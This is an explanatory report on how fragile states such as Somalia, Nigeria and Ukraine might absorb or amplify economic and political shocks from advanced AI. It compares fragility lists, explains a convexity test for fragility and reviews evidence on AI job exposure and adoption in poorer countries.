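# How Fragile States Might Absorb or Amplify Shocks from Advanced AI

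## Fragile states and the shocks AI could bring

A fragile state is a country with high exposure to risk and little capacity to manage it. Droughts, coups and falling export prices can hit almost any country, but a fragile state has little tax revenue and few civil servants to respond with, and its police and courts may not reach much of its territory. Between one billion and just over two billion people live in fragile states, depending on the list used, including most of the world's extremely poor people.

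Advanced AI could bring these countries a new kind of shock, a large outside change that they did not choose. Some shocks would be harmful, such as the loss of call-centre work for foreign clients. Others would be welcome. For example, a clinic with no doctor might get decent medical advice by phone. People disagree about how fragile states would respond. A country amplifies harmful shocks if doubling the size of a shock more than doubles the damage, and absorbs them otherwise.

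### Who counts as fragile

No official list has general acceptance. Three organisations publish the best-known ones, and they measure different things.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, uses the definition closest to the plain one above. *States of Fragility 2025* (2025) defines fragility as exposure to risk combined with too little resilience to deal with it, whether in a state, a system or a community. The OECD scores 177 "contexts", a term that allows it to include territories such as the West Bank and Gaza, on six dimensions: economic, environmental, human, political, security and societal. *The state of fragility in 2025* (2025), which presents the main findings, lists 43 contexts with high fragility and 18 with extreme fragility. Those 61 contexts are home to 2.1 billion people, a quarter of humanity, and 72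 percent of the world's extreme poor.

That edition is still the newest, and the OECD's topic page, *Conflict and fragility*, was citing its figures in June 2026. Its scores stop at 2023, so they don't reflect the political violence of 2024 or anything since. The list changes slowly, though, and 50 of the 56 contexts the OECD identified in 2016 are still among the 61. In the latest round, Gabon, Lebanon, Malawi and Rwanda joined the list, while Benin, Honduras and Lesotho left it.

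In July 2026 the World Bank changed how it classifies fragile states. Until then it published one list in two parts, the first for countries in conflict and the second for countries with weak institutions. The last one, the *FY26 List of Fragile and Conflict-affected Situations*, covers the year to June 2026 and names 38 countries and territories, 21 of them under conflict. In its strategy for 2026 to 2030, the World Bank (2026) explained that it was dropping the list because it looked backward, relying on the previous year's deaths and institutional scores. The scores were also a poor proxy for fragility, since some countries with fairly good scores collapsed anyway, while many small island states had low scores and no prospect of war.

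Two independent lists have replaced it, as the World Bank's *Fragility, Conflict, and Violence* (2026) sets out. The first names 24 countries where political violence is widespread. A country qualifies if at least 20 percent of its people live in districts or provinces with elevated deaths from conflict, and the current list uses deaths between June 2025 and May 2026. The second list covers institutional fragility and includes countries that score below 3.0 on the Bank's rating of policies and institutions, but only if they are eligible for the Bank's fund for the poorest countries. A richer country with failing institutions and little fighting therefore appears on neither list.

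The Bank deliberately leaves two other groups of countries off the conflict list. It does not list countries for criminal violence, because it has no expertise in law enforcement. It also monitors countries that could slide into conflict within two or three years, but it keeps those assessments confidential and draws up no formal list, because it reasonably fears that naming a country would help bring the conflict about. As a result, the public lists are worst at identifying the countries that an outside shock might push into conflict.

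The Fund for Peace, a non-profit organisation in Washington, compiles the *Fragile States Index* by adding up countries' scores on 12 indicators of pressure, among them factionalised elites, group grievance, economic decline, brain drain, public services and external intervention. The maximum total is 120, and a higher score is worse. The Fund for Peace's *Fragile States Index Annual Report 2024* (2024), still the latest edition on its website in November 2026, ranks Somalia first of 179 countries with 111.3 points and Norway last with 12.7. The index has bands such as "warning" and "alert" but no single line between fragile and not fragile, so it is more useful for ranking countries than for counting how many are fragile.

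All of these methods give each country a single category or number, which some researchers think is a mistake. The German Institute of Development and Sustainability, or IDOS (2025), scores states separately on authority, capacity and legitimacy, which mean roughly whether the state controls violence, whether it can provide services, and whether its people accept its rule. Somalia and Yemen do badly on all three. Ghana and Sierra Leone are weak mainly in capacity, while Russia and Venezuela are weak in capacity and legitimacy but do better on authority. Separate scores are useful for thinking about AI because a system for watching citizens and a system for diagnosing malaria affect different weaknesses.

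The number of people counted as living in fragile states depends on the list used. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations*, a World Bank working paper by Hill, Khadan and Selcuk, puts the population of the 39 economies on the Bank's 2025 list at more than 1 billion. The OECD's figure is about twice that, partly because its list includes populous countries, such as Bangladesh and Pakistan, that the Bank's list left out. The OECD's approach is the best fit for a question about shocks because it weighs risk against the means of coping with it, but most of the economic evidence uses the World Bank's old list.

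### Three countries under one label

The word "fragile" can cover very different countries. The World Bank placed Somalia, Nigeria and Ukraine in the conflict half of its last combined list, but they have little else in common. They fall into three different World Bank income groups, according to copies of the classification from two medical societies. ASPNR's *Low income countries* lists Somalia as low income and Nigeria as lower middle income, and the Neurocritical Care Society's *World Bank Countries List December 2025* (2025) lists Ukraine in a higher group than either.

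| | Somalia | Nigeria | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Bank, last combined list | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| OECD, 2025 | Among the 61 | High fragility | Medium to low fragility |
| The Fund for Peace, 2024 | 111.3 (1st) | 96.6 (15th) | 93.1 (22nd) |
| Income group | Low | Lower middle | Upper middle |

Somalia has had decades of civil war, and the militant group Al-Shabaab is still fighting there. Most livelihoods depend on crops and herds, which need rain. Even so, the OECD found political and social progress there, and the country now has a national payment system. Nigeria is a populous oil exporter with large cities. Its scores on the OECD's human dimension, which includes health and education, have improved more than almost any other country's since 2015, while its politics have become more fragile.

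The lists disagree most about Ukraine. A method that counts deaths has to include it, but the OECD rates its overall fragility as medium to low, even though it rates its security fragility as severe. Ukraine's political institutions, society and people's skills have held up through the war, and its government has improved its cybersecurity. Sustained support from donor countries partly explains this. So a country can be under enormous strain and still have a working state. Anyone who predicts what AI will do to "fragile states" should say which of these three countries the prediction fits.

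### The economic starting point

Fragile states as a group were falling behind before AI had much effect on them. AP's *World Bank warns that 39 fragile states are falling further behind* (2025) reports that output per person in the 39 economies has fallen by an average of 1.8 percent a year since 2020, while in other developing countries it has grown by 2.9 percent a year. After five years at those rates, output per person would be about 9 percent lower in the fragile states and about 15 percent higher in the other developing countries.

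The decline is real but heavily concentrated in the worst cases, so the average makes the typical fragile state look worse than it is. The OECD, using medians and its own longer list, found growth per person of around 2 percent in contexts of high fragility and negative growth only in those of extreme fragility. Much of the gap probably comes from weighting. *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* (Khadan and Selcuk, 2025), a set of slides for the World Bank, weights growth by the size of each economy, so a large economy at war affects the average far more than a small one at peace.

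Estimates of poverty in fragile and conflict-affected economies depend less on method. The World Bank's *Fragile and Conflict-Affected Situations* reports that nearly 40 percent of people in these economies live in extreme poverty. StratNews Global's *World Bank calls for support to conflict hit economies amid US cuts* reports that over 420 million people there live on less than $3 a day, more than in the rest of the world combined. *An Evaluation of the World Bank Group Strategy for Fragility*, by the Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, puts these economies' share of the world's extreme poor at 50 percent in 2024 and projects 60 percent by 2030.

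Many fragile states are not at war. AP reports that 21 of the 39 are in active conflict. The OECD found organised violence in 27 of its 61 contexts in 2023, and the World Bank's new list of countries with widespread political violence has 24 entries. The World Bank estimates that five years after a high-intensity conflict starts, output per person is about 20 percent below what forecasters had expected before it. Khadan and Selcuk define high intensity as at least 150 deaths per million people in the first year, after four years below that level, and only 14 conflicts between 2006 and 2023 qualify. The forecasts were also made a year before the fighting, and if they were too optimistic about countries close to war, the estimated loss is too high. Still, only a very large forecasting error could explain the whole loss.

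Fragile states also have few buffers. The World Bank counts around 70 percent of the 39 economies as in debt distress or at high risk of it, so their governments cannot easily borrow in a bad year. These economies also depend heavily on commodity exports, whose prices swing. The OECD's 61 contexts hold a quarter of the world's people but received less than 5 percent of foreign direct investment in 2023. Children in the World Bank's group get six years of schooling on average. Nearly three-quarters of the economies in that group had been on the Bank's list for over a decade, which suggests that even good policy works slowly in them.

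### State capacity, informal work and AI

State capacity is a government's ability to tax, keep order, enforce rules and deliver services. Khadan and Selcuk measure it with indices of government effectiveness, rule of law and regulatory quality, and find that it is weak in fragile economies. It also depends on knowledge of the population, which is easy to overlook. The OECD points out that many of these governments have no recent census, and that a large share of their people often have no birth certificate or identity papers. Without such records, a government cannot easily identify people to send them money.

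The same difficulty arises with the informal economy, meaning work and business outside registration, taxation, labour law and social insurance. The OECD reports that 82 percent of workers in Africa are informal, the highest share of any region. A street trader or casual labourer who loses income has no employer to pay severance and no unemployment insurance to claim, and the loss may never appear in official figures.

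AI exposure is the share of jobs whose tasks AI could perform or assist. Displacement is the loss of work or hiring because AI does the task instead. High exposure does not always lead to displacement, since an exposed worker may use AI to get more done. A country can also lose an important industry to AI even though its overall exposure is low.

The strongest AI models in late 2026 come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They work as agents, meaning that a person sets a goal and the model plans and carries out a long series of steps on a computer. They can often do a programming job that would take a skilled person a day or longer, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's permission, are Chinese and trail the strongest models by months. For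 a poor ministry or an armed group, being free of the developer's control could easily matter more than having the best model.

Fewer than 43 percent of people in the OECD's 61 fragile contexts use the internet, so AI would affect many of them through its use by employers, officials, soldiers and donors before they used it themselves.

### How AI could reach these countries

There are six main routes.

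- **Work and trade:** AI could do the call-centre, freelance and data-labelling work that people in poorer countries sell to foreign clients, or help those people to sell more of it.
- **Surveillance:** software that can follow faces, calls and messages could let a government with few officials keep watch over many more of its citizens.
- **Information:** cheap and fluent text, audio and video in local languages could help influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to change what a population believes or does politically.
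- **Public services:** AI could supply expertise that clinics, schools and ministries lack, and the World Bank's *How are governments using AI?*, a survey of 60 economies, found governments at every income level experimenting with it, though often informally and for single tasks.
- **Aid and other state revenue:** AI could alter what donors are willing to give and what a country's exports earn, at a time when the United States is already cutting back its aid, as described in Reuters' *World Bank urges aid for economies in conflict as US pushes cuts* (2025).
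- **Armed conflict:** AI could give armies and rebels cheaper drones, targeting and hacking, in a world that already has a record number of conflicts, according to the Institute for Economics and Peace's *Global Peace Index Briefing 2026* (2026).

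## What it means to absorb or amplify a shock

In *State Fragility*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2025) propose defining fragility by how a country responds to shocks, rather than by a list of weaknesses, as most definitions do. They call a system fragile if it amplifies harmful shocks and responds less than proportionally to helpful ones. Responses to helpful shocks also matter for AI, because a country that loses heavily when AI replaces its export work may also gain little from the cheap expertise AI makes available.

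The idea comes from Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare and extreme events. *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012) illustrates it with a coffee cup, which survives thousands of small knocks but breaks in a single fall to the floor. If harm were proportional to force, the knocks would have added up and broken the cup long ago. Taleb and Douady conclude that anything that has lasted must be nearly immune to small shocks, so harm must grow faster than the size of the shock.

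This argument is convincing for cups but less so for countries, because countries can repair themselves between shocks and can also decline a little every year for decades without ceasing to exist. We need evidence to tell whether a particular country amplifies shocks.

### A worked example

Suppose an invented country loses s + 0.5s² percent of a year's output to a harmful shock of size s. It loses 2 + 2 = 4 percent to a shock of size 2, so it loses 8 percent in total to two such shocks with time to recover in between. It loses 4 + 8 = 12 percent to a single shock of size 4. A second country, which loses s percent, loses 4 percent either way. The table adds a third invented country, which loses 3s percent.

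| Harmful shocks | Loss of s + 0.5s² | Loss of s | Loss of 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of size 4 | 12 | 4 | 12 |
| Two of size 2 | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Four of size 1 | 6 | 4 | 12 |

The country that loses 3s is very sensitive to shocks, but it does not amplify them. Four shocks of size 1 harm it as much as one shock of size 4. Anyone who saw only the shock of size 4 could not tell this country from the one that amplifies, since both lose 12. This is a serious problem for the real evidence.

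In a country that amplifies shocks, the speed of a shock matters as well as its size. If AI took over the country's call-centre work in one year, the damage could be much greater than if the same jobs disappeared over ten years, because workers would have less time to find other jobs and the government would have less time to find other revenue. Predicting the damage therefore requires a forecast of how quickly AI will displace jobs, as well as how many.

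The loss also depends on what else happens at the same time. When shocks of sizes a and b arrive together, the loss under the formula exceeds the sum of the two separate losses by a × b. If lost call-centre work and a cut in foreign aid are each a shock of size 2, the total loss is 8 if they happen in different years and 12 if they happen in the same year. Shocks with separate causes still combine in this way if they drain the same budget.

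For helpful shocks, suppose the gain is the square root of s. A shock of size 1 brings a gain of 1 and a shock of size 4 a gain of 2, so quadrupling the shock only doubles the gain. If both formulas held for a country, it would lose 12 from a harmful shock of size 4 and gain 2 from a helpful shock of the same size.

### Taleb's test

Nobody knows the true formula for any real country. Taleb's test gets around this by using three estimates of the outcome: one for a shock of size s, one for a slightly smaller shock, and one for a slightly larger shock. Taleb, Canetti and colleagues (2012), in *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks*, write it as

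H = [f(s + d) + f(s − d)] / 2 − f(s)

where f is the outcome, such as a bank's profit, and d is a small change in the shock. If H is zero, the response is proportional. If H is negative, a slightly worse shock does more extra harm than a slightly milder one would save, and the system is fragile. When f measures losses instead, the sign flips and a positive H indicates fragility.

In the worked example with s = 4 and d = 1, the country that amplifies loses 17.5 from a shock of size 5 and 7.5 from a shock of size 3. The average is 12.5, which is 0.5 more than the 12 it loses from a shock of size 4. For the countries that lose s and 3s, the difference is zero. The test therefore distinguishes the amplifying country from the one that loses 3s, even though both lose 12 from a single shock of size 4.

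The test's main attraction is that it can work even with a poor model. A model can be wrong about how large losses will be but right that they are accelerating, just as a badly marked tape measure gives the wrong height for a child but still shows that the child is growing. But this requires the model's errors to be fairly regular, and a bad model of how a country responds to AI could easily be wrong about the acceleration too.

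Taleb and colleagues designed the test for banks and public debt. In one of their examples, the French bank Société Générale discovered a trader's hidden bets in January 2008 and sold about $70 billion of stock index futures in three days. Selling so much so quickly pushed prices down. Ten sales of $7 billion, spread over weeks or months, would have cost the bank far less. Governments can face a similar problem when higher debt raises their borrowing costs, which then add to the debt.

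### Three types of fragility

Cebotari and colleagues do not run this test on countries. They look at what has already gone wrong, and sort it into three types.

Chronic fragility is the inability to grow over a long period. The measure covers the 81 low-income and lower-middle-income countries. Forty-three of them had average growth per person below the group's median in all three of the periods 1970–2023, 1980–2023 and 1990–2023. That median averaged between 1.5 and 1.8 percent a year, depending on the period, and at 1.5 percent income per person takes about 47 years to double. The measure then excludes Côte d'Ivoire, Djibouti, Kenya, Senegal and Togo, because their growth, averaged over three years at a time, stayed above the median throughout the latest decade. This leaves 38 chronically fragile countries. Senegal is the least certain of the five exclusions, because its growth weakened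 in 2022 and 2023.

This test measures a weak response to helpful shocks rather loosely. It compares countries with one another, so many would fail it even if all 81 began to grow quickly. It also cannot distinguish a country that wasted its opportunities from one that had few.

An economy is fragile to stress if its output collapses in response. The study found 448 recessions between 1970 and 2024 and picked out the 106 steepest, in which output fell by more than 3.5 percent a year on average or more than 5.1 percent in a single year. It set aside 52 that came with armed conflict or the break-up of a state, since those had a different cause, and counted the other 54 as fragile responses. Output fell by an average of 5 percent a year in these recessions, compared with 1.1 percent in ordinary ones, and they lasted about twice as long.

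Dependence on a single activity, such as oil or tourism, was the main weakness behind about 43 percent of the 54 collapses. Debt, mismanagement or similar economic vulnerabilities were the main weakness behind another 39 percent. A country that came to depend on call centres would have much the same weakness as an island that depends on tourism.

The paper measures how far output fell but not how large the shock was. Macao, which depends on gambling and tourism, had the steepest collapse of any economy on the list when the pandemic kept visitors away. That may have been a proportional response to an enormous shock, in which case Macao was not fragile by the paper's definition.

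Research that starts from the shock addresses the question more directly. *Macroeconomic Challenges of Fragility and Policies for Stability and Growth* (Miksjuk, Bisca and colleagues, 2026) found that external shocks, such as changes in export and import prices, have a stronger and longer-lasting effect on fragile economies than on others. This is good evidence that fragile economies are sensitive to shocks, but weaker evidence that they amplify them, because a country that loses 3s would also look worse than its neighbours.

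Political fragility to stress means a breakdown of the political order. A country meets this definition if it had a coup or coup attempt between 2020 and 2024, or if internal conflict killed more than 10 people per million in any year from 2020 to 2023. Twenty-eight countries qualify, more than half of them in sub-Saharan Africa. Cebotari and colleagues leave out countries under attack from abroad, since an invasion is weak evidence of whether a country can settle its own disputes peacefully.

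The three types together cover 59 countries, and only South Sudan has all three. Forty-three of the 59 were also on the World Bank's list or the OECD's 2022 list. The OECD has since added three of the remaining 16.

### What the coup study found

The best evidence of amplification comes from politics. In *Political Fragility*, Cebotari, Chueca-Montuenga and colleagues (2024) trained a machine-learning model on successful and failed coups around the world from 1970 to 2019. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a random sample of the data. They used the model to estimate a country's chance of a coup from the previous year's data, then calculated how much each factor contributed to each estimate.

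Some of the factors are structural and change slowly, such as poverty, inequality, weak institutions, a young population and a history of coups. Others are stressors, such as weak growth, food inflation or worsening security, which can appear within a year or two. In countries with strong structures, stressors hardly changed the risk of a coup. In countries with weak structures, the risk rose more when stressors appeared and fell faster when they receded.

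In the model, risk was also markedly higher when growth dropped below about 2 to 4 percent, and higher still when weak growth coincided with high inflation. Similarly, in the worked example, two shocks in the same year did more damage than the same shocks in separate years.

The faster fall in risk is compatible with fragile countries responding weakly to good news, because the two findings concern different outcomes. A fragile state might gain very little growth from an AI opportunity and still become considerably safer from coups, because a little growth reduces coup risk more there. If so, comparing countries only by how much output they gain from AI would understate what fragile states gain.

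The model was tested on coups in 2020–22, which were not in the data used to build it. Nine of the 10 countries that had coups were among the 25 it ranked as most at risk; the exception was Myanmar. The model scored 0.878 on a standard scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

That is a good result, but it gives only limited support to the claim about amplification. Most of the model's success came from the structural factors, so it is better at identifying which countries are at risk than at predicting when a coup will happen. A model that left out amplification and ranked countries only by poverty and past coups might have done nearly as well. The paper also warns that its results do not establish causes.

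Niger illustrates both the strength and the limits of the model. Its predicted risk rose from the 72nd percentile in 2020 to the 99th in 2022, and the army took power in July 2023. On 29 August 2026, soldiers fought forces loyal to the military rulers in the capital in an apparent attempt to seize power, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). Someone using the model would have expected more trouble in Niger, but the country's recent history would have suggested the same.

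A coup can also make the original shock worse. Aya and Tucker (2026) estimate in *Political Fragility* that a coup lowers economic growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and around five points in total over the following five years. Households and firms spend and invest less, and foreign sanctions often add to the damage. Weak growth is also associated with a higher risk of coups, so a country can get caught in a cycle of coups and weak growth. This is probably one of the main ways a moderate economic shock becomes a large one.

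### Fragility, poverty and exposure

Poverty and fragility often go together, but they are different. Malawi is poor and has grown slowly for decades, so it counts as chronically fragile. Yet it had none of the 54 steep recessions, and in the early 2020s it had no coup and no internal conflict above the threshold. On this evidence, Malawi absorbs harmful shocks and gains little from helpful ones. If AI harmed Malawi as much as the shocks of the past half-century did, the most likely result would be more stagnation, which is a real problem but a different one from collapse.

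The reassurance is limited, because Cebotari and colleagues average output over three years, which can hide a single terrible harvest. National output is also a weak indicator of how close poor households are to hunger.

Richer countries can be fragile too. Most of the ten economies that had a steep recession in 2021–24, including Barbados, Fiji and Macao, were not low-income. Across the whole period, chronically fragile countries did not have steeper recessions than other countries.

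Exposure describes how much of a shock reaches a country, and fragility describes whether the country absorbs or amplifies it. In the worked example, the country that amplifies loses 4 from a shock of size 2. The country that loses s would need a shock of size 4, or twice the exposure, to lose as much. In Ukraine, by contrast, the shock of Russia's invasion was enormous, but Cebotari and colleagues regard the country's response as evidence of resilience.

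### States that only look stable

Authoritarian rule is harder to separate from fragility, because a firm dictatorship may be sturdy or may only look sturdy. Cebotari and colleagues report that about 92 percent of coups since 1950 took place under autocracies. But in their model, the estimated risk was low for both the most autocratic and the most liberal governments, and highest for those in between. Sub-Saharan Africa is an exception, since most coups there have happened under the most autocratic governments.

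Syria only looked stable before its civil war. In *The Calm Before the Storm*, a 2015 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Taleb and the intelligence expert Gregory Treverton called its earlier calm "pseudo-stability". The Assad family had ruled for four decades, and many observers expected its police state to survive the protests that spread across the Middle East in 2011. By the end of 2013, the civil war had killed more than 100,000 people. Taleb and Treverton argued that by suppressing small disturbances, the government had left the country with no recent practice at recovering from them and had hidden how weak it was.

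Taleb's test might have missed this. If a state loses nothing from shocks smaller than 5 but loses 30 from larger ones, the test gives zero at s = 2 and d = 1, and the state appears perfectly robust. The test detects the threshold only if one of its three estimates lies beyond it, and government censorship of bad news makes that threshold hard to locate. A state that has already collapsed may also appear robust, because it has little left to lose from another shock.

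The essay offers five warning signs to use instead: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, little political change, and no record of surviving past shocks. These signs have had mixed success. Taleb and Treverton called Venezuela fragile, and its output then fell for eight years. They also called Lebanon robust, because it had come through civil war and was coping with a large influx of Syrian refugees. But in 2019 Lebanon's economy went into one of the steepest recessions on the IMF list, largely because of debt, which was one of the five warning signs. The signs are useful, but it takes judgement to decide which of them matters most in a given country.

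### Objections to the framework

Economic growth is a narrow measure of how a country is doing. Cebotari and colleagues defend its use by arguing that, in poor countries, income per person is closely correlated with nutrition, health, schooling and access to clean water. This is a fair defence for economic shocks but not for political harm, since a government could use AI to find and jail thousands more of its critics without any visible change in output.

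The thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, as the paper acknowledges. A threshold of 10 deaths per million leaves out Nigeria despite its serious insurgency, because its population is so large. A threshold of 100 would leave out far more, keeping only 17 percent of the country-years with conflict in 2020–23. The list is therefore reliable for extreme cases like South Sudan, but not for countries near the threshold.

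A more basic worry is circularity, because if the only evidence that a state was fragile is that it collapsed, fragility cannot explain the collapse. Cebotari and colleagues try to avoid this by estimating hidden fragility in advance from its causes, and the coup model shows that this can work. But they have done it in detail only for coups. They also don't publish forecasts for countries that have not yet had a coup, because naming them would be sensitive, so outsiders cannot check the forecasts that matter most.

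Finally, the data include no AI shocks. The coup model was trained on events up to 2019, and the recessions on the list had causes such as oil prices, debt crises and the pandemic. Past shocks are still a reasonable guide where AI affects a country in familiar ways, since a government that loses export income faces the same budget shortfall whatever the cause. But they are less useful if AI changes the state itself. For example, if software lets a weak government watch its officers closely, the old link between weak institutions and coups may no longer hold. The damage from AI could also outlast most recessions, because an industry it replaces may never come back.

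## Whether low exposure to AI protects poor economies

Few people in the poorest countries do the kind of work that AI does best. A farmer in Niger or a porter in Mogadishu has little to fear from a program that drafts letters and fills in forms. Some economists therefore expect AI to disrupt jobs much less in fragile states than in rich countries. The argument has four steps:

1. AI affects desk work first.
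2. Fragile states have little desk work.
3. Employers and workers there are slow to adopt AI.
4. AI will therefore displace few workers there in the near future.

The World Bank's *AI’s impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries* makes much the same argument, and adds that many workers in low-income countries lack the electricity and internet access that AI requires. The argument is largely right about 2025 but less reassuring about the next ten years, because AI and its use are changing quickly, and because a country can suffer from AI without losing many jobs to it at home.

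### How exposure scores work

Researchers calculate a job's exposure to AI from the tasks that make it up. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, built one widely used index with a Polish research institute. It covers nearly 30,000 tasks from Poland's official list of occupations and rates how feasible it would be to automate each one with generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. The ratings draw on expert reviewers, AI models and a survey of 1,640 workers.

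In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler (2026) apply this index to 135 countries. They classify each occupation by the average score of its tasks and how much those scores vary. In clerical jobs, most tasks score high, so AI could take over most of the job. An office manager's task scores vary more, so AI is more likely to help with some tasks and leave the rest to a person. They then add up the workers in each type of occupation to get a country's share of exposed jobs.

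Exposure estimates don't measure what employers do with AI. Suppose 15 percent of a country's jobs are exposed, employers use AI in a tenth of those jobs, and a tenth of the jobs where they use it disappear. The country loses 0.15 percent of its jobs. If employers use AI in six-tenths of the exposed jobs instead, the loss rises to 0.9 percent with the same exposure. If AI makes workers more productive and their employers expand, the country may gain jobs.

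The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) compares six measures of exposure to AI and finds correlations of 0.55 to 0.91 between them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the measures share much of their method. They all rely on judgements of what AI can do, treat the tasks in a job as fixed, and leave out new jobs that AI might create.

### What the percentages count

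Published estimates of exposure vary widely, mostly because they count different things. The World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5 percent of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation, compared with 14.2 percent in high-income countries. Its separate estimates of how many jobs AI could make more productive are much closer for the two groups.

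In October 2026, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, used a broader measure when she told a meeting in Bangkok that AI could affect about 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies and 23 percent in low-income countries (allAfrica, 2026). These figures include jobs that AI improves as well as jobs that it eliminates. *Labor Market Exposure to AI* (2023), by IMF economists, adjusts exposure for whether AI is likely to complement workers or replace them, but it uses data from only six countries, none of them low-income.

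| Share of all jobs | Poorer countries | Richer countries |
|---|---|---|
| At risk of automation (World Bank) | 4.5% (low- and middle-income) | 14.2% (high-income) |
| Could become more productive (World Bank) | 16.2% (low- and middle-income) | 18.7% (high-income) |
| Exposed in any way (Gmyrek and colleagues) | About 15% (low-income) | About 32% (high-income) |
| Affected in any way (IMF, in allAfrica) | 23% (low-income) | 60% (advanced) |

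Estimates of exposure depend heavily on the threshold researchers use, but every broad measure puts exposure two to three times higher in rich countries. So the claim that fragile states have little desk work holds up, though more for some than for others. The 4.5 percent figure is an average for a group of countries ranging from Somalia to Brazil. In low-income countries such as Somalia, Gmyrek and colleagues find that less than 3 percent of workers are in jobs at risk of automation. In upper-middle-income countries such as Ukraine, the share is about 10 percent for women and 6 percent for men.

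The figures for the most fragile countries are also partly guesswork. Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and Sudan are among the 135 countries, but the detailed job surveys don't cover them. For countries like these, the paper uses exposure scores from the surveyed country that looks most similar in job mix, internet use, region, income and population.

Another problem is that standard scores assume an accountant in Accra does the same tasks as one in Warsaw. Using skills surveys from 46 countries, Gmyrek and colleagues show that workers in poorer countries do less analytical work even within the same occupation. Correcting for this moves Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka well down the exposure ranking. But the correction may reduce the expected gains from AI more than the expected losses, because AI helps workers with most analytical tasks. The lower rankings are therefore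 weaker evidence that poor countries are safe than they seem. The surveys of poorer countries are also at least ten years old.

### Adoption is low but uneven

By April 2025, nearly 25 percent of internet users in high-income countries used OpenAI's ChatGPT. Only 0.7 percent did in low-income countries, and 4.7 percent in lower-middle-income ones. The World Bank points out that differences in exposure are far too small to explain this gap. Internet users in high-income countries are 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT as those in low-income countries, but exposure is only three times as high. The gap is even wider when measured against the whole population, because a smaller share of people in poor countries are online.

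Businesses in some poorer countries are much closer to American levels of AI use. The World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five employees in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand. About 20 percent had recently used an AI chatbot, compared with 34 percent in the United States, but adoption in Kenya and Nigeria was similar to the American level. Even among Nigerian firms that keep their records mainly by hand, 21 percent used AI in some form. Nigeria is on every major list of fragile states, so slow adoption is a poor assumption for at least one large fragile economy.

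A firm can use a chatbot without cutting any jobs, however. Job losses are more likely when a firm hands whole processes to AI, and only 10 percent of firms in the six countries did that or used AI agents, compared with 24 percent in the United States. The survey also leaves out informal businesses, where most Nigerians work.

Past trends suggest that AI will reach poorer countries sooner than earlier technologies did. The World Bank estimates that the steam engine took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20. Middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, but in low-income countries, under 1 percent of internet users were using it more than two years later.

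### Evidence from job adverts

Displacement is harder to measure than exposure, and the broadest evidence comes from online job adverts. The World Bank report draws on *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), a background paper by Huang, Liu, Wang and Yu that tracks adverts from 2021 to 2025 in 84 economies, half of them high-income. The paper examines whether, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers advertised fewer of the jobs that AI can most easily replace.

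In an earlier American study, three of the four researchers, Liu, Wang and Yu, used 285 million job adverts to compare occupations that AI could easily replace with occupations that were about equally exposed but harder to replace. A recession would probably reduce hiring in both groups, so if hiring falls further in the more replaceable occupations, AI is a likely cause.

In the study of 84 economies, adverts for replaceable jobs fell sharply on average in high-income countries. The estimated fall in the other 42 economies was much smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is the most direct support for the view that AI has so far displaced few workers in poorer countries.

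The study's evidence from job adverts is weak for the poorest countries. It combines low-income countries with much richer ones such as Brazil, and the World Bank acknowledges that the data do not fully represent low- and middle-income countries. Many employers in the poorest countries hire through relatives, personal contacts or notices on a gate, and never advertise online. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also points out that adverts record what employers want when they hire, not what happens to existing staff, so the data don't cover dismissals. The data end in 2025, so they largely miss the effect of AI agents that can finish a day's programming work without help.

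An average close to zero can also hide large losses in a few occupations. According to the World Bank, AI has already reduced monthly job listings in South Asia by about 20 percent in the white-collar occupations most exposed to AI and easiest to replace. The decline was greatest in firms with foreign owners or customers, which include the region's call centres and software exporters.

### Scenarios to 2035

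The World Bank also models how exposure might grow by 2035, using data from 48 countries, 18 of them high-income. The table shows the share of employment in low- and middle-income countries that is exposed in any way, so its figures are not comparable with the 4.5 percent of jobs at risk of automation.

| Scenario | What it assumes | Exposed employment in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate progress | Each year, AI reaches 2.5% of the occupations not yet exposed | 25% |
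| Moderate progress with more office work | The same, while the job mix moves towards that of rich countries over 40 years | Just above 30% |
| Advanced progress | Each year, AI reaches 10% of the occupations not yet exposed, including routine manual ones | Above 50% |

Over ten years, AI reaches about 22 percent of the occupations not exposed today at the moderate pace. At the advanced pace, which would require breakthroughs in robotics and other physical uses of AI, it reaches about 65 percent of them, including many factory and farm jobs.

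The World Bank considers moderate progress the most likely scenario, which is defensible for manual work. Robots that can weed an uneven field are much harder to build than software that can write, and they would also have to cost less than a labourer who earns a few dollars a day. In a poor country, farm work could be exposed for many years before it was worth automating.

The moderate scenario looks too cautious for desk work. It counts only occupations that become newly exposed to AI, but much of the recent progress has been in work that AI could already assist, such as programming. A programmer who used AI for suggestions in 2023 may now be competing with an agent that does the whole task. The scenario does not include this change because the job counts as exposed in both years.

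Rich countries have a much larger share of jobs at risk of automation than poor countries, but a similar share that AI could assist. If better models put half of the assisted jobs at risk, the share at risk would rise from 4.5 to 12.6 percent in low- and middle-income countries and from 14.2 to 23.6 percent in high-income countries. The share in rich countries would then be less than twice that in poorer ones, instead of more than three times. The actual shift would probably be smaller in the poorest countries, where many of the assisted jobs belong to drivers and shop assistants, whom software alone cannot replace.

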